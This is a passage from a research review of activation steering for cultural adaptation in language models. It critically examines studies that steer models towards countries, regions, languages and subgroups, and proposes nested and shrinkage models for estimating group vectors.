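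| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single difference of means | 11 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Pairwise differences, affine | 36 | 14 | 12 | 35 |
| PCA | 26 | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| Factor analysis | 26 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 24 | 24 | 31 | 51 |
| Local factor model | 65 | 47 | 4 | 25 |

Representations built from at most 30 countries can therefore make a model name others. This is relevant to midpoints because a random sample mixes several countries' directions, and steering with it often makes the model name a specific country that was not among them. This is some evidence that the countries' directions are related. However, the table has no row for unsteered answers, which also mention countries occasionally, and it gives counts instead of shares, which favors methods that name more countries overall. The main text also counts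 the withheld countries as "unseen", while the appendix counts only countries outside the full list of 30.

The two methods that learn from a large general collection of text have the highest counts. The researchers find it less surprising that these methods go beyond the list, because that text mentions most countries. Among the other methods, pairwise differences have the highest counts in the two Gemma models, and PCA has the highest in Llama.

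The concept score is lenient for countries. Under the grading instructions, an output can get the full score of 2 for words such as "national", "foreign" or "border" without naming a country. The score is further in doubt because, in Gemma-3-27B and for some methods in Qwen, some of the real concepts scored lower than a control set of random nouns. Even a perfect score would only mean that the model can be made to talk about countries, whereas cultural steering aims to make advice suit a country that the advice may never name.

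### Steering with Cultural Embeddings

Khanuja and colleagues test that aim more directly. They use sparse autoencoder features to build a vector from the average of the other countries to the target country, and add it at every layer that the autoencoders cover. The models respond to creative writing prompts. Two language models act as judges, comparing each steered text with one that the model wrote after the sentence "I am from Thailand", with the target country's name in place of Thailand as needed. If the judges disagree, the comparison counts as a tie.

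In the best configuration, with Gemma-2-9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On rarity, where less common cultural details score higher, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with naming the country beat naming it alone in 55% of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

Two features of the design favour steering. First, for each country, the researchers chose the smallest steering strength at which the texts stayed fluent and scored higher than texts generated with the country named in the prompt. They may have made this choice using the same prompts as in the final comparison. If so, steering was guaranteed a higher average score. Second, the prompt used for comparison is weak. "I am from Thailand" includes no request for Thai content, while the MAXBENCH prompt is an explicit instruction to talk about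 the concept throughout. This probably explains much of why prompting does worse than steering here but better in MAXBENCH.

The results vary widely between countries.

| Target | Steering alone: wins, ties, losses | Steering and naming: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 19, 3, 3 | – |
| Australia | 17, 6, 2 | – |
| United States | 10, 9, 6 | – |
| Russia | 10, 5, 10 | 11, 6, 8 |
| Israel | 5, 10, 10 | 9, 10, 6 |
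| Egypt | 5, 9, 11 | 13, 7, 5 |

Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vectors for Egypt and Israel contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country, and they don't explain why. The vectors may mostly represent the Middle East as a region, as they would if countries were arranged in a tree with a long step to each region and a short step from there to each country. Naming Egypt would then supply the missing step to the country. The researchers could test this by asking judges which country the steered texts seem to describe.

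They also report that steering towards Japan makes answers more similar to the prototypes for South Korea and China, and take this as a sign of coherent cultural subspaces. But those prototypes share features with Japan's, including one for references to Asian ethnicity, so any text that resembles the Japanese prototype will resemble the other two, even if everything in it is specific to Japan. Their finding that steering spreads answers more evenly over the 22 countries is also circular, because they measure an answer's country with the same prototypes they used to steer it. The judges' verdicts are better evidence because they depend only on the text.

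### One culture's vector in other languages and tasks

Veselovsky and colleagues test whether a vector works outside the prompts it came from. They build a separate vector for each country the same way they built their universal vector, by comparing questions with and without a sentence that names the country. They keep pairs in which that sentence changes the model's choice from the foreign answer to the local one. They then add the vector at a single layer of Gemma-2-9B while the model answers questions that name no country.

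Steering helps from around layer 19 to layer 28. On questions in other languages, vectors from English prompts work as well as vectors from translated prompts. Both raise the share of local answers from 56% to 72%, averaged over the five countries, so the information that makes an answer Turkish is not tied to Turkish text. Naming the country works better than steering and gives 89% local answers.

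To test transfer between tasks, the researchers compute vectors from questions about people's names alone and use them on other kinds of question.

| Questions about | No vector | Vector from names only | English vector from all tasks | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely names | 55% | 77% | 73% | 91% |
| Home cities | 47% | 90% | 87% | 100% |
| Culture (written by a language model) | 48% | 62% | 61% | 84% |
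| Culture (from CulturalBench) | 74% | 80% | 79% | 88% |

The transfer from names to cities is very strong, but both kinds of question mainly require the model to work out which country it is in. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, the gain is six percentage points, and each of the two figures compared has an uncertainty of about four points. Either the vector carries a country's identity better than its customs, or customs depend more on the situation than a constant vector allows. Part of the gain may come from the model avoiding the American option, as with the universal vector.

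When a model writes thirty stories from the same prompt, naming the country in the prompt makes the stories more alike, while steering leaves them nearly as varied as stories written with no country specified. Language models acting as judges also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture. However, steering lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

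A much simpler method is to put one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question. In Gemma-2-9B, this shrank the gap between questions that don't name a country and questions that do from about 35 to 16 percentage points, roughly as much as a steering vector did.

### A weak result on moral dilemmas

Steering did poorly when it was tested as a comparison method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. The paper's benchmark presents dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people or animals. For each of 20 countries, the researchers measure six of the model's preferences, such as how strongly it favours the young over the old or the many over the few. They then calculate the distance between these preferences and those of people in that country, so lower is better.

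| Method, with the model Phi-4 | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.454 |
| A description of the country's survey values in the prompt | 0.452 |
| A fixed shift in the scores of the two answers | 0.439 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | 0.403 |
| Answers from several personas | 0.364 |
| The paper's own method | 0.346 |

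Steering reduced the distance by only 5%, while the paper's own method reduced it by 24%. That method averages the model's answers as four personas from the country and pulls each decision towards earlier ones for that country. A fixed vector may work poorly on these dilemmas because a country's six preferences can differ from the model's in different directions.

But the benchmark is also a poor test of whether a method can tell countries apart. Randomly switching off parts of the network uses no information about any country, yet it beats steering. The researchers acknowledge that the distance measure rewards less extreme decisions, which random disruption tends to produce. When they gave their own method the wrong country's profile in two other models, the distance rose by only 0.001 to 0.003 in the smaller model and by about 0.02 in the larger one. Steering's low rank therefore reflects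 how little it moderated the model's answers at least as much as any failure to represent a country.

### Moving along survey axes

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses the fifth formula. The researchers turned ten survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. One is about whether a company should replace religious holidays with ones that employees choose. They ran the model on each dilemma with one answer and then with the other, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They averaged these differences for each axis over half of the dilemmas and used the other half for testing.

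Only the steering strength, α, depends on the target country. For Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, the researchers chose the α that brought the model's choices closest to each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In principle, the same two vectors could steer a model to any country on the map. The three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, differed considerably in how far they moved.

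The main difficulty was that steering the model along one axis also moved it along the other, which the researchers call latent entanglement. This happened with vectors, with prompts and with both together. The entanglement resembles a correlation in the human data, where secular societies also tend to score higher on self-expression. A model trained on text about such societies could be expected to represent the two traits together.

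Entanglement need not prevent a researcher from reaching a particular point if the model responds linearly. Suppose that one unit along either axis also moves the model half a unit along the other. To make it one unit more secular with no change in self-expression, the researcher solves

a₁ + 0.5a₂ = 1

0.5a₁ + a₂ = 0

The solution is a₁ = 1.33 and a₂ = −0.67. The correction requires more steering in total, and the amount grows with the coupling. With a coupling of 0.9, the same move needs 5.3 units along one axis and −4.7 along the other, which could easily damage the text. Some combinations of values, such as very secular with little self-expression, would then be hard to reach even though some real countries have them.

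Human answers give the dilemmas some support. Among 65 Vietnamese respondents, choices in the dilemmas matched direct survey answers to a statistically significant degree on six of the ten topics. On the other four, a model could reach Vietnam's coordinates without choosing as Vietnamese people would.

### Which transfers researchers have tested

None of these studies tests a transfer between two arbitrary countries.

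| Study | What the prompt specifies | Where steering moves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Appapogu and colleagues | No country | Random points in a representation of up to 30 countries |
| Khanuja and colleagues | No country, or the target | One of 22 countries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | No country | The country linked to the language, or the United States with a negative α |
| *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* | The country's language | One of 20 countries |
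| *Scenario-based Probing* | No country, or the target | The survey position of one of four countries |

The model always starts from its default or from a prompt that already agrees with the target. Even the negative vectors used by Veselovsky and colleagues only steer the model back towards the American answers it tends to give anyway. In the closest experiment to steering from any culture to any other, Chen and colleagues gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, but the predicted country didn't change.

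Steering between named countries is likely to be harder. When a prompt says that a dinner takes place in Brazil, the word "Brazil" has activations at its own position, and later layers can use them when computing every new word. A vector added only where the model writes its answer doesn't change those activations, so they continue to shift the answer toward Brazil. Adding the vector at every position, including the country's name, would reduce this problem. Steering from the default has a different difficulty, because the default may lie outside the space that the countries span.

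A direct test could use the norms in CultureLens. The prompt would describe a situation in Brazil, the researcher would add the vector from Brazil to Japan, and judges would check whether the advice follows the Japanese norm, the Brazilian one or neither. The most informative control is a vector of the same length to Japan from the wrong source, such as Nigeria. If subtracting the true source matters, the vector from Brazil should work better. If both work equally well, only the target affects the advice, and the 5,550 transfers reduce to 75, one for each target. A few hundred pairs, some neighbouring and some far apart, would be enough for this test.

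## Regions, languages and subcultures

A transfer from Brazil to Japan treats each country as a single point. But people also share customs with others who have the same religion or language, or who live in the same wider region or part of a country. If a model also represents these groups, a researcher might be able to steer it towards Yoruba customs rather than Nigerian customs in general.

### A nested model for small groups

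A nested model adds one more level to the tree of regions and countries. The mean activation for a group of people is

m(group) = m̄ + a + b + s

For the Yoruba, one of Nigeria's largest peoples, m̄ is the average over all countries, a is the step from m̄ to West Africa, b the step from West Africa to Nigeria, and s the step from Nigeria to the Yoruba. Each step is a difference between two averages. The theory of hierarchical concepts predicts that the steps are perpendicular, but a researcher can calculate them even if they are not.

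The step to the group is the hardest to estimate, because there are fewer texts about the Yoruba than about Nigeria. The average of a few texts is noisy, while the country mean is more reliable but misses whatever is specific to the group. Shrinkage combines the two:

estimate = country mean + w × (group average − country mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance between the true means of groups in the same country, σ² is the variance between texts about the same group, and n is the number of texts. Suppose τ² is 1, σ² is 20 and n is 20. The noise in the group's average is then 20/20 = 1, so w is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the country mean is (4, 0) on two axes and the group's average is (6, 2), the estimate is (5, 1).

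| Texts about the group | Weight of the group's own data | Squared error, group average alone | Squared error, country mean alone | Squared error, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The errors in the table are averages over many groups. The error is larger for a group that differs unusually strongly from the rest of its country, such as a religious community with its own calendar and dress, because the formula treats part of the group's real difference as noise.

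Random sets of texts can be used to estimate the variances. With the numbers above, the average of 20 random texts about Nigeria typically has a squared distance of about 1 from the country mean. If the averages for real groups have a squared distance of about 2, the difference of about 1 is the variance between groups. This variance can depend on the direction. On an axis where it is only 0.1, the weight for 20 texts falls to 0.09.

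Using a single weight for all directions doesn't affect steering from Nigeria to the Yoruba, because it only shortens the step, which a larger steering strength can undo. It matters when steering starts from the model's default, because the weight then changes the balance between the Nigerian and Yoruba parts of the step. Using a separate weight for each direction matters in both cases, because it removes the noisiest parts of the step.

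Many groups don't fit inside one country. Brazilians of Japanese descent may share some customs with Japan, and shrinking their vector towards Brazil would remove half of that similarity if w is one half. A researcher could instead measure how far the group lies along the line from Brazil to Japan:

λ = (m_group − m_Brazil) · (m_Japan − m_Brazil) / ‖m_Japan − m_Brazil‖²

The estimate would then shrink towards the point a fraction λ of the way to Japan. Religions need a similar extension, because the representations of Muslims in Nigeria, India and Indonesia may share a part that belongs to none of the three countries.

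### Regional features in Cultural Embeddings

Features that respond to several neighbouring countries are evidence for the regional step. Khanuja and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that rank among the 50 most distinctive for at least three of their 22 countries. In Gemma-2-9B, they list ten features shared by China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand, seven shared by England, Scotland, Ireland and the United Kingdom, and six shared mainly by France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature that responds to olives and olive oil.

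Unrelated countries would not produce such groups, but some features are stronger evidence of a regional step than others. The olive feature reflects something the four countries share, but several of the East Asian features have automatic descriptions that mention only China, such as "locations in China". A steering vector for Thailand would include these features, so what the model treats as regional may be partly specific to China.

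The researchers also found that features for British people and organisations are well below average in texts about East Asia. They conclude that a model represents a culture partly through the absence of features from distant cultures. However, these features can't have negative activations, so one that is active only for the British Isles has an average above zero and would be below average for every other country, near or far.

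The choice of countries limits which regions can appear. Egypt is the only African country on the list, India the only South Asian one and Mexico the only Latin American one. A researcher can't separate the regional part from the country part when a region has only one country on the list. Egypt and Turkey share a feature for Islam, but the catalogue lists it as unique to each of them.

The selection method also favours regions over countries, and countries over smaller groups, because it ranks features by mutual information with the country label. If each of the 22 labels has the same number of statements and features are either on or off, a feature that is on for all statements about the four British and Irish labels, and no others, has 0.68 bits of mutual information. A feature that is on for all the Scottish statements and no others has 0.27 bits. A feature for a minority custom that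 appears in a tenth of the Scottish statements has 0.02 bits, and would probably not be selected even if it identified the minority perfectly.

England, Scotland and the United Kingdom are separate labels, although the first two are parts of the third. To steer towards Scotland, the method subtracts the average of the other 21 labels. Only two of these, England and the United Kingdom, also contain what is generally British, so the subtraction removes just 2/21 of it. The remaining 90% may make the model write about Britain in general. Subtracting England alone would remove the whole British part and leave the difference between Scotland and England. This would work better for a model that already writes about Britain, but steering a model that defaults to America also requires the British part.

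### A regional hub among African languages

The most detailed evidence on a single region comes from *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, a study from September 2026. The researchers inserted 44 names of cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half African and half Western, into 37 templates to make 1,628 English sentences. Gemini 3 Pro translated these into nine African languages and three control languages (Danish, Finnish and Quechua). For each language, the researchers subtracted Gemma 4 31B's average activation for sentences with Western names from its average for sentences with African names.

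This gives each language its own direction from "Western" to "African". The researchers call the African languages a regional semantic hub if their directions are more similar to each other than to those of the controls. The table shows average cosines at six of the twelve sampled layers, including layer 59, the last of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | Between African languages | African language and control | Within the Niger–Congo family | Niger–Congo and Afro-Asiatic |
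|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 19 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 34 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 59 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The nested model gives a rough breakdown of the language directions at layer 19. Assuming each direction has length 1 and is a sum of perpendicular parts, about 35% of its squared length is common to all the languages, 40% is common to the African languages, and 25% is specific to each language. The regional part is strongest between layers 14 and 24, where language family makes no visible difference. Swahili and Zulu, both Niger–Congo languages, are on average as close to Afro-Asiatic languages such as Hausa and Amharic as to other members of their own family. In the last layer, language family matters more than region.

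The sentences are the same in every language, so their topics can't explain the hub. Translation errors might explain it, since errors common to the African languages would make their directions more alike, and no one independently checked the translations. Differences in how the model splits words into tokens could also explain it. Scarce training text seems less likely to be the cause, because Quechua also has little and falls outside the hub, but one language is a weak control. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, since they treat the 36 pairs of African languages as independent although each language appears in eight of them. In a second model, Aya Expanse 32B, five African languages were significantly closer to each other than to Finnish, the only control, at just 2 of 11 layers.

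The researchers also compared three languages of Nigeria. Yoruba and Igbo, both Niger–Congo languages, were closer to each other than to Hausa at 11 of the 12 layers, by 0.12 on average. The comparison holds the country fixed but doesn't isolate language family, because Yoruba and Igbo are both southern languages and Hausa is mainly northern. It also provides little evidence about the customs of the three peoples. The Yoruba data contain a translated sentence about the location of Bamako, the capital of Mali, rather than descriptions of Yoruba life.

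A separate experiment tested steering in English. For each of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, the researchers took 200 pairs of sentences, one about the country and one about the West, and added the average difference in activations at layer 24 as a steering vector. They then gave the model 40 prompts that named no country, including one that asked for the nickname of the national football team. Without steering, the model named Australia's Socceroos. With each country's vector, it gave the correct nickname for that country's team.

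| Target | Answers that match the target | The same with random vectors | Answers that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 89% | 8% | 62% |
| South Africa | 79% | 8% | 55% |
| Ghana | 71% | 4% | 44% |
| Kenya | 68% | 5% | 54% |

The first column of results counts answers that contain a word from a list for the target country, and the second counts answers that another language model attributes to that country. The last column counts answers that meet both criteria. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each country on the same prompts, which inflates the results somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between these results and those for random vectors. They didn't compare steering with simply naming the country.

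Confusion between neighbouring countries also gives some support for a regional part. At a steering strength of 30, the Ghana vector produced Nigerian answers 39.1% of the time and Ghanaian answers 38.6% of the time. At 50, Nigerian answers fell to 15.0%. The vector may contain a West African part, which favours both countries, and a smaller Ghanaian part. If the model already mentions Nigeria more readily, the Ghanaian part would outweigh that tendency only at higher strengths. The confusion could also come from the scoring, because dishes such as suya, a spicy meat skewer, are popular in both countries.

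The steering vectors come from English sentences, while the hub comes from translations. The researchers never steered with the hub's directions, so the experiments don't show that the hub affects what the model writes.

### Separating language from country

Texts about Japan in Japanese and texts about Brazil in Portuguese differ in both country and language, so subtracting their mean activations can't separate the two. The language part can be large. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they calculated the average activation and the directions in which activations vary most around it. The average and these directions define an affine subspace for each language, with a median of 335 dimensions out of 768.

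Chang and colleagues then projected a language's activations onto different subspaces and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The language's own subspace did little harm, while another language's did considerable harm. Much of that harm disappeared in the middle layers when they moved the other language's subspace to the first language's average. In layers 6 to 11, two centred subspaces differed on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees. Activations for different languages in this model therefore vary along similar axes but around different averages.

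Moving activations from one language's average towards another's can change the language of the output. When Chang and colleagues added the difference between two language averages and also projected activations onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. Country differences are computed in the same way, by subtracting one mean from another, so country means from texts in different languages may steer a model towards a language as well as a culture. The study included only two African languages and tested one model. That model is much smaller than current ones and fills in blanks instead of writing continuous text.

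To separate the parts, a researcher needs texts in which language and country vary independently. French and English texts about Canada and France would be enough for a small test. The average difference between the French and English texts gives the language part, and the average difference between the texts about Canada and France gives the country part. If the two parts simply add up, the following sum is zero:

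m(French, Canada) − m(English, Canada) − m(French, France) + m(English, France)

A result clearly different from zero would be interesting in itself, because French texts about Canada are often about Quebec. It could reflect what the model associates with French in Canada, or only the choice of topics. To tell which, the researcher would also have to translate the same texts into both languages.

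*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compares a language vector with a country vector in Gemma 3 12B. The language vector, for English, is the average difference in activations between questions in English and the same questions in another language. The country, or localising, vector is the average difference between questions with and without a cultural context such as "in Greece". The two vectors are closely aligned in shallower layers and become nearly perpendicular in deeper ones, most of all at layer 28 of 48.

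The English and localising vectors are nearly perpendicular, as one would expect if they were unrelated. A researcher can therefore add the localising vector in deep layers without also pushing the model towards or away from English. The steering results are consistent with this, since the English vector helped most with general knowledge at layer 20 and the localising vector helped most with cultural questions at layer 28. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that vectors from English prompts work in other languages, which is further evidence that localisation does not depend on one language.

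Separating language from country completely would discard useful information, because the language of a question is often the only clue to which country it concerns. Someone who asks in Greek for the emergency number probably wants the one for Greece. Han and colleagues tested training methods that make a model's representations of different languages more alike. One method raised accuracy on general knowledge by 1.9 percentage points but lowered it by 3.4 points on questions from BLEnD, a benchmark on everyday life in different countries.

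The language of a question can also be a misleading clue to the user's country. In that test, the correct answer to a question in Spanish is always the one for Spain, so a model loses points for an answer that would suit Mexico. A model that did well on this test would give worse answers to people who speak a language outside its assumed home country, including migrants and their descendants.

Language vectors alone have little effect on how well models answer cultural questions. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* describes a system that adds them to Qwen2.5-72B and other models for a competition based on BLEnD. The vectors come from the translated sentences in FLORES, which aren't about culture. Steering improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points for any combination of language and region, and by less than half a point on average in every configuration. It lowered accuracy for some regions.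 Random vectors had effects close to zero, so the language vectors did have an effect, though not a reliably useful one.

Part of the reason may be that the official prompt already named the region and the language. There was also little room for improvement in places such as Ecuador and Mexico, where the submitted system scored 97.5% and 94.9%. The two countries share one Spanish vector, so it can't help the model tell them apart. That would require a country vector, and a vector for Spanish speakers in one part of Mexico would require texts about that part.

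### One global space or many local ones

The nested model has one set of axes for the whole world, whereas the mixture of local subspaces that Shafran and colleagues proposed in February 2026 gives each region of activation space its own centre and axes. To steer with this mixture, a researcher first moves the activation towards a centre and then adjusts it along that centre's axes. If Nigeria had its own region, the axes there would capture differences within Nigeria, such as those between Hausa and Igbo customs.

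One of their experiments suggests that the centres contain most of the information about where a place is. It uses RAVEL, a test of whether a method can find and change the part of a model's activations that represents a place's continent, country or language. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres and local axes together scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 60% for country. The centres alone scored 86%, 64% and 59%. On a different task, involving the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, removing the local axes cut the score from 80% to 39%.

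This doesn't rule out a global space. A method that learns one subspace per attribute from labelled examples scored 84% for continent, 70% for language and 68% for country, outperforming the local model on two of the three. The attributes are facts about places, and the main experiments don't include any about customs or cultural groups.

Small groups would probably not get their own region, because the training favours regions that explain many activations. Shafran and colleagues trained their models on 100 million activations, or about 12,000 per region in a model with 8,000 regions. In Gemma-2-2B, many regions also form around a particular word, so texts about Yoruba and Igbo weddings might both fall into a region for weddings. But in 61% of cases, at least one of a region's three nearest neighbours had the same theme, so several regions together could represent Nigeria.

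A researcher could test whether a religious axis is global or local by calculating the difference vector between Catholics and Protestants in Germany, doing the same for the United States, and taking the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine would be high for a global axis and near zero for unrelated local axes. With too few texts, however, noise would lower the cosine. Given the variances from the shrinkage example and 20 texts per group, half of each vector's squared length is noise, so even identical axes would give a cosine of only about 0.5.

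### Whose customs a country mean represents

Experiments below the level of countries have mostly studied location. For American states, Gurnee and Tegmark, and later Karkada and colleagues, studied only location. Zou and colleagues included Assam and Northern Nigeria but didn't compare them specifically with the rest of India or Nigeria. The steering experiments by Appapogu, Veselovsky, Khanuja and their colleagues have no vectors for dialect groups, diasporas or religious minorities, so their results for countries can't show whether a model represents such groups well enough to be steered towards them.

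The experiments have a mean for each country, which lies closest to the group that the texts describe most. Suppose that 85% of the statements about the United Kingdom describe English customs and 15% describe Scottish ones. The British mean would then lie 15% of the way from the English mean to the Scottish mean, and steering towards "British" would mostly produce English customs. Cultural Embeddings labels England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately, so Khanuja and colleagues could measure this imbalance with their existing prototypes.

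Weighting England and Scotland equally would put the mean halfway between them, although far more people live in England. Weighting by population would represent the typical resident better but give small groups almost no influence. No choice of weights gives a single point that represents every group.

The texts can also present a group's custom as a national one. Khanuja and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write statements about lesser-known customs, and asked it to include regional variations but not to name the regions. A custom from one region was therefore presented as a fact about the whole country. In the African study, one of the sentences used to build the Nigerian vector describes the robes that Yoruba men wear at parties. Steering with that vector may produce Yoruba details, which the scoring would count as correct for Nigeria.

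Subtracting other countries exaggerates what is unusual about the target country. Habits shared across borders largely cancel out, but a rare custom remains if texts mention it often, and stronger steering amplifies it further. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, and some of their published examples come close. When steered towards India and told that the user was from there, Gemma-2-9B reviewed an imaginary gadget by praising a divine flute "from the house of Lord Krishna". The review draws on Hinduism and leaves out India's Muslims, Christians and Sikhs.

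For Egypt, the prompt asked for a short story about a boy and his kite. With only the country named, the boy was called Youssef and flew a red and gold kite from his grandfather. With steering added, he was called Ka-Ra, and his kite had hieroglyphs and a picture of the god Horus. The two language models acting as judges gave the steered story an average of 6 out of 10 for cultural faithfulness and the unsteered story 5. Readers in Egypt might well reverse that order, and Muslim and Coptic readers could disagree about what a faithful story would contain.
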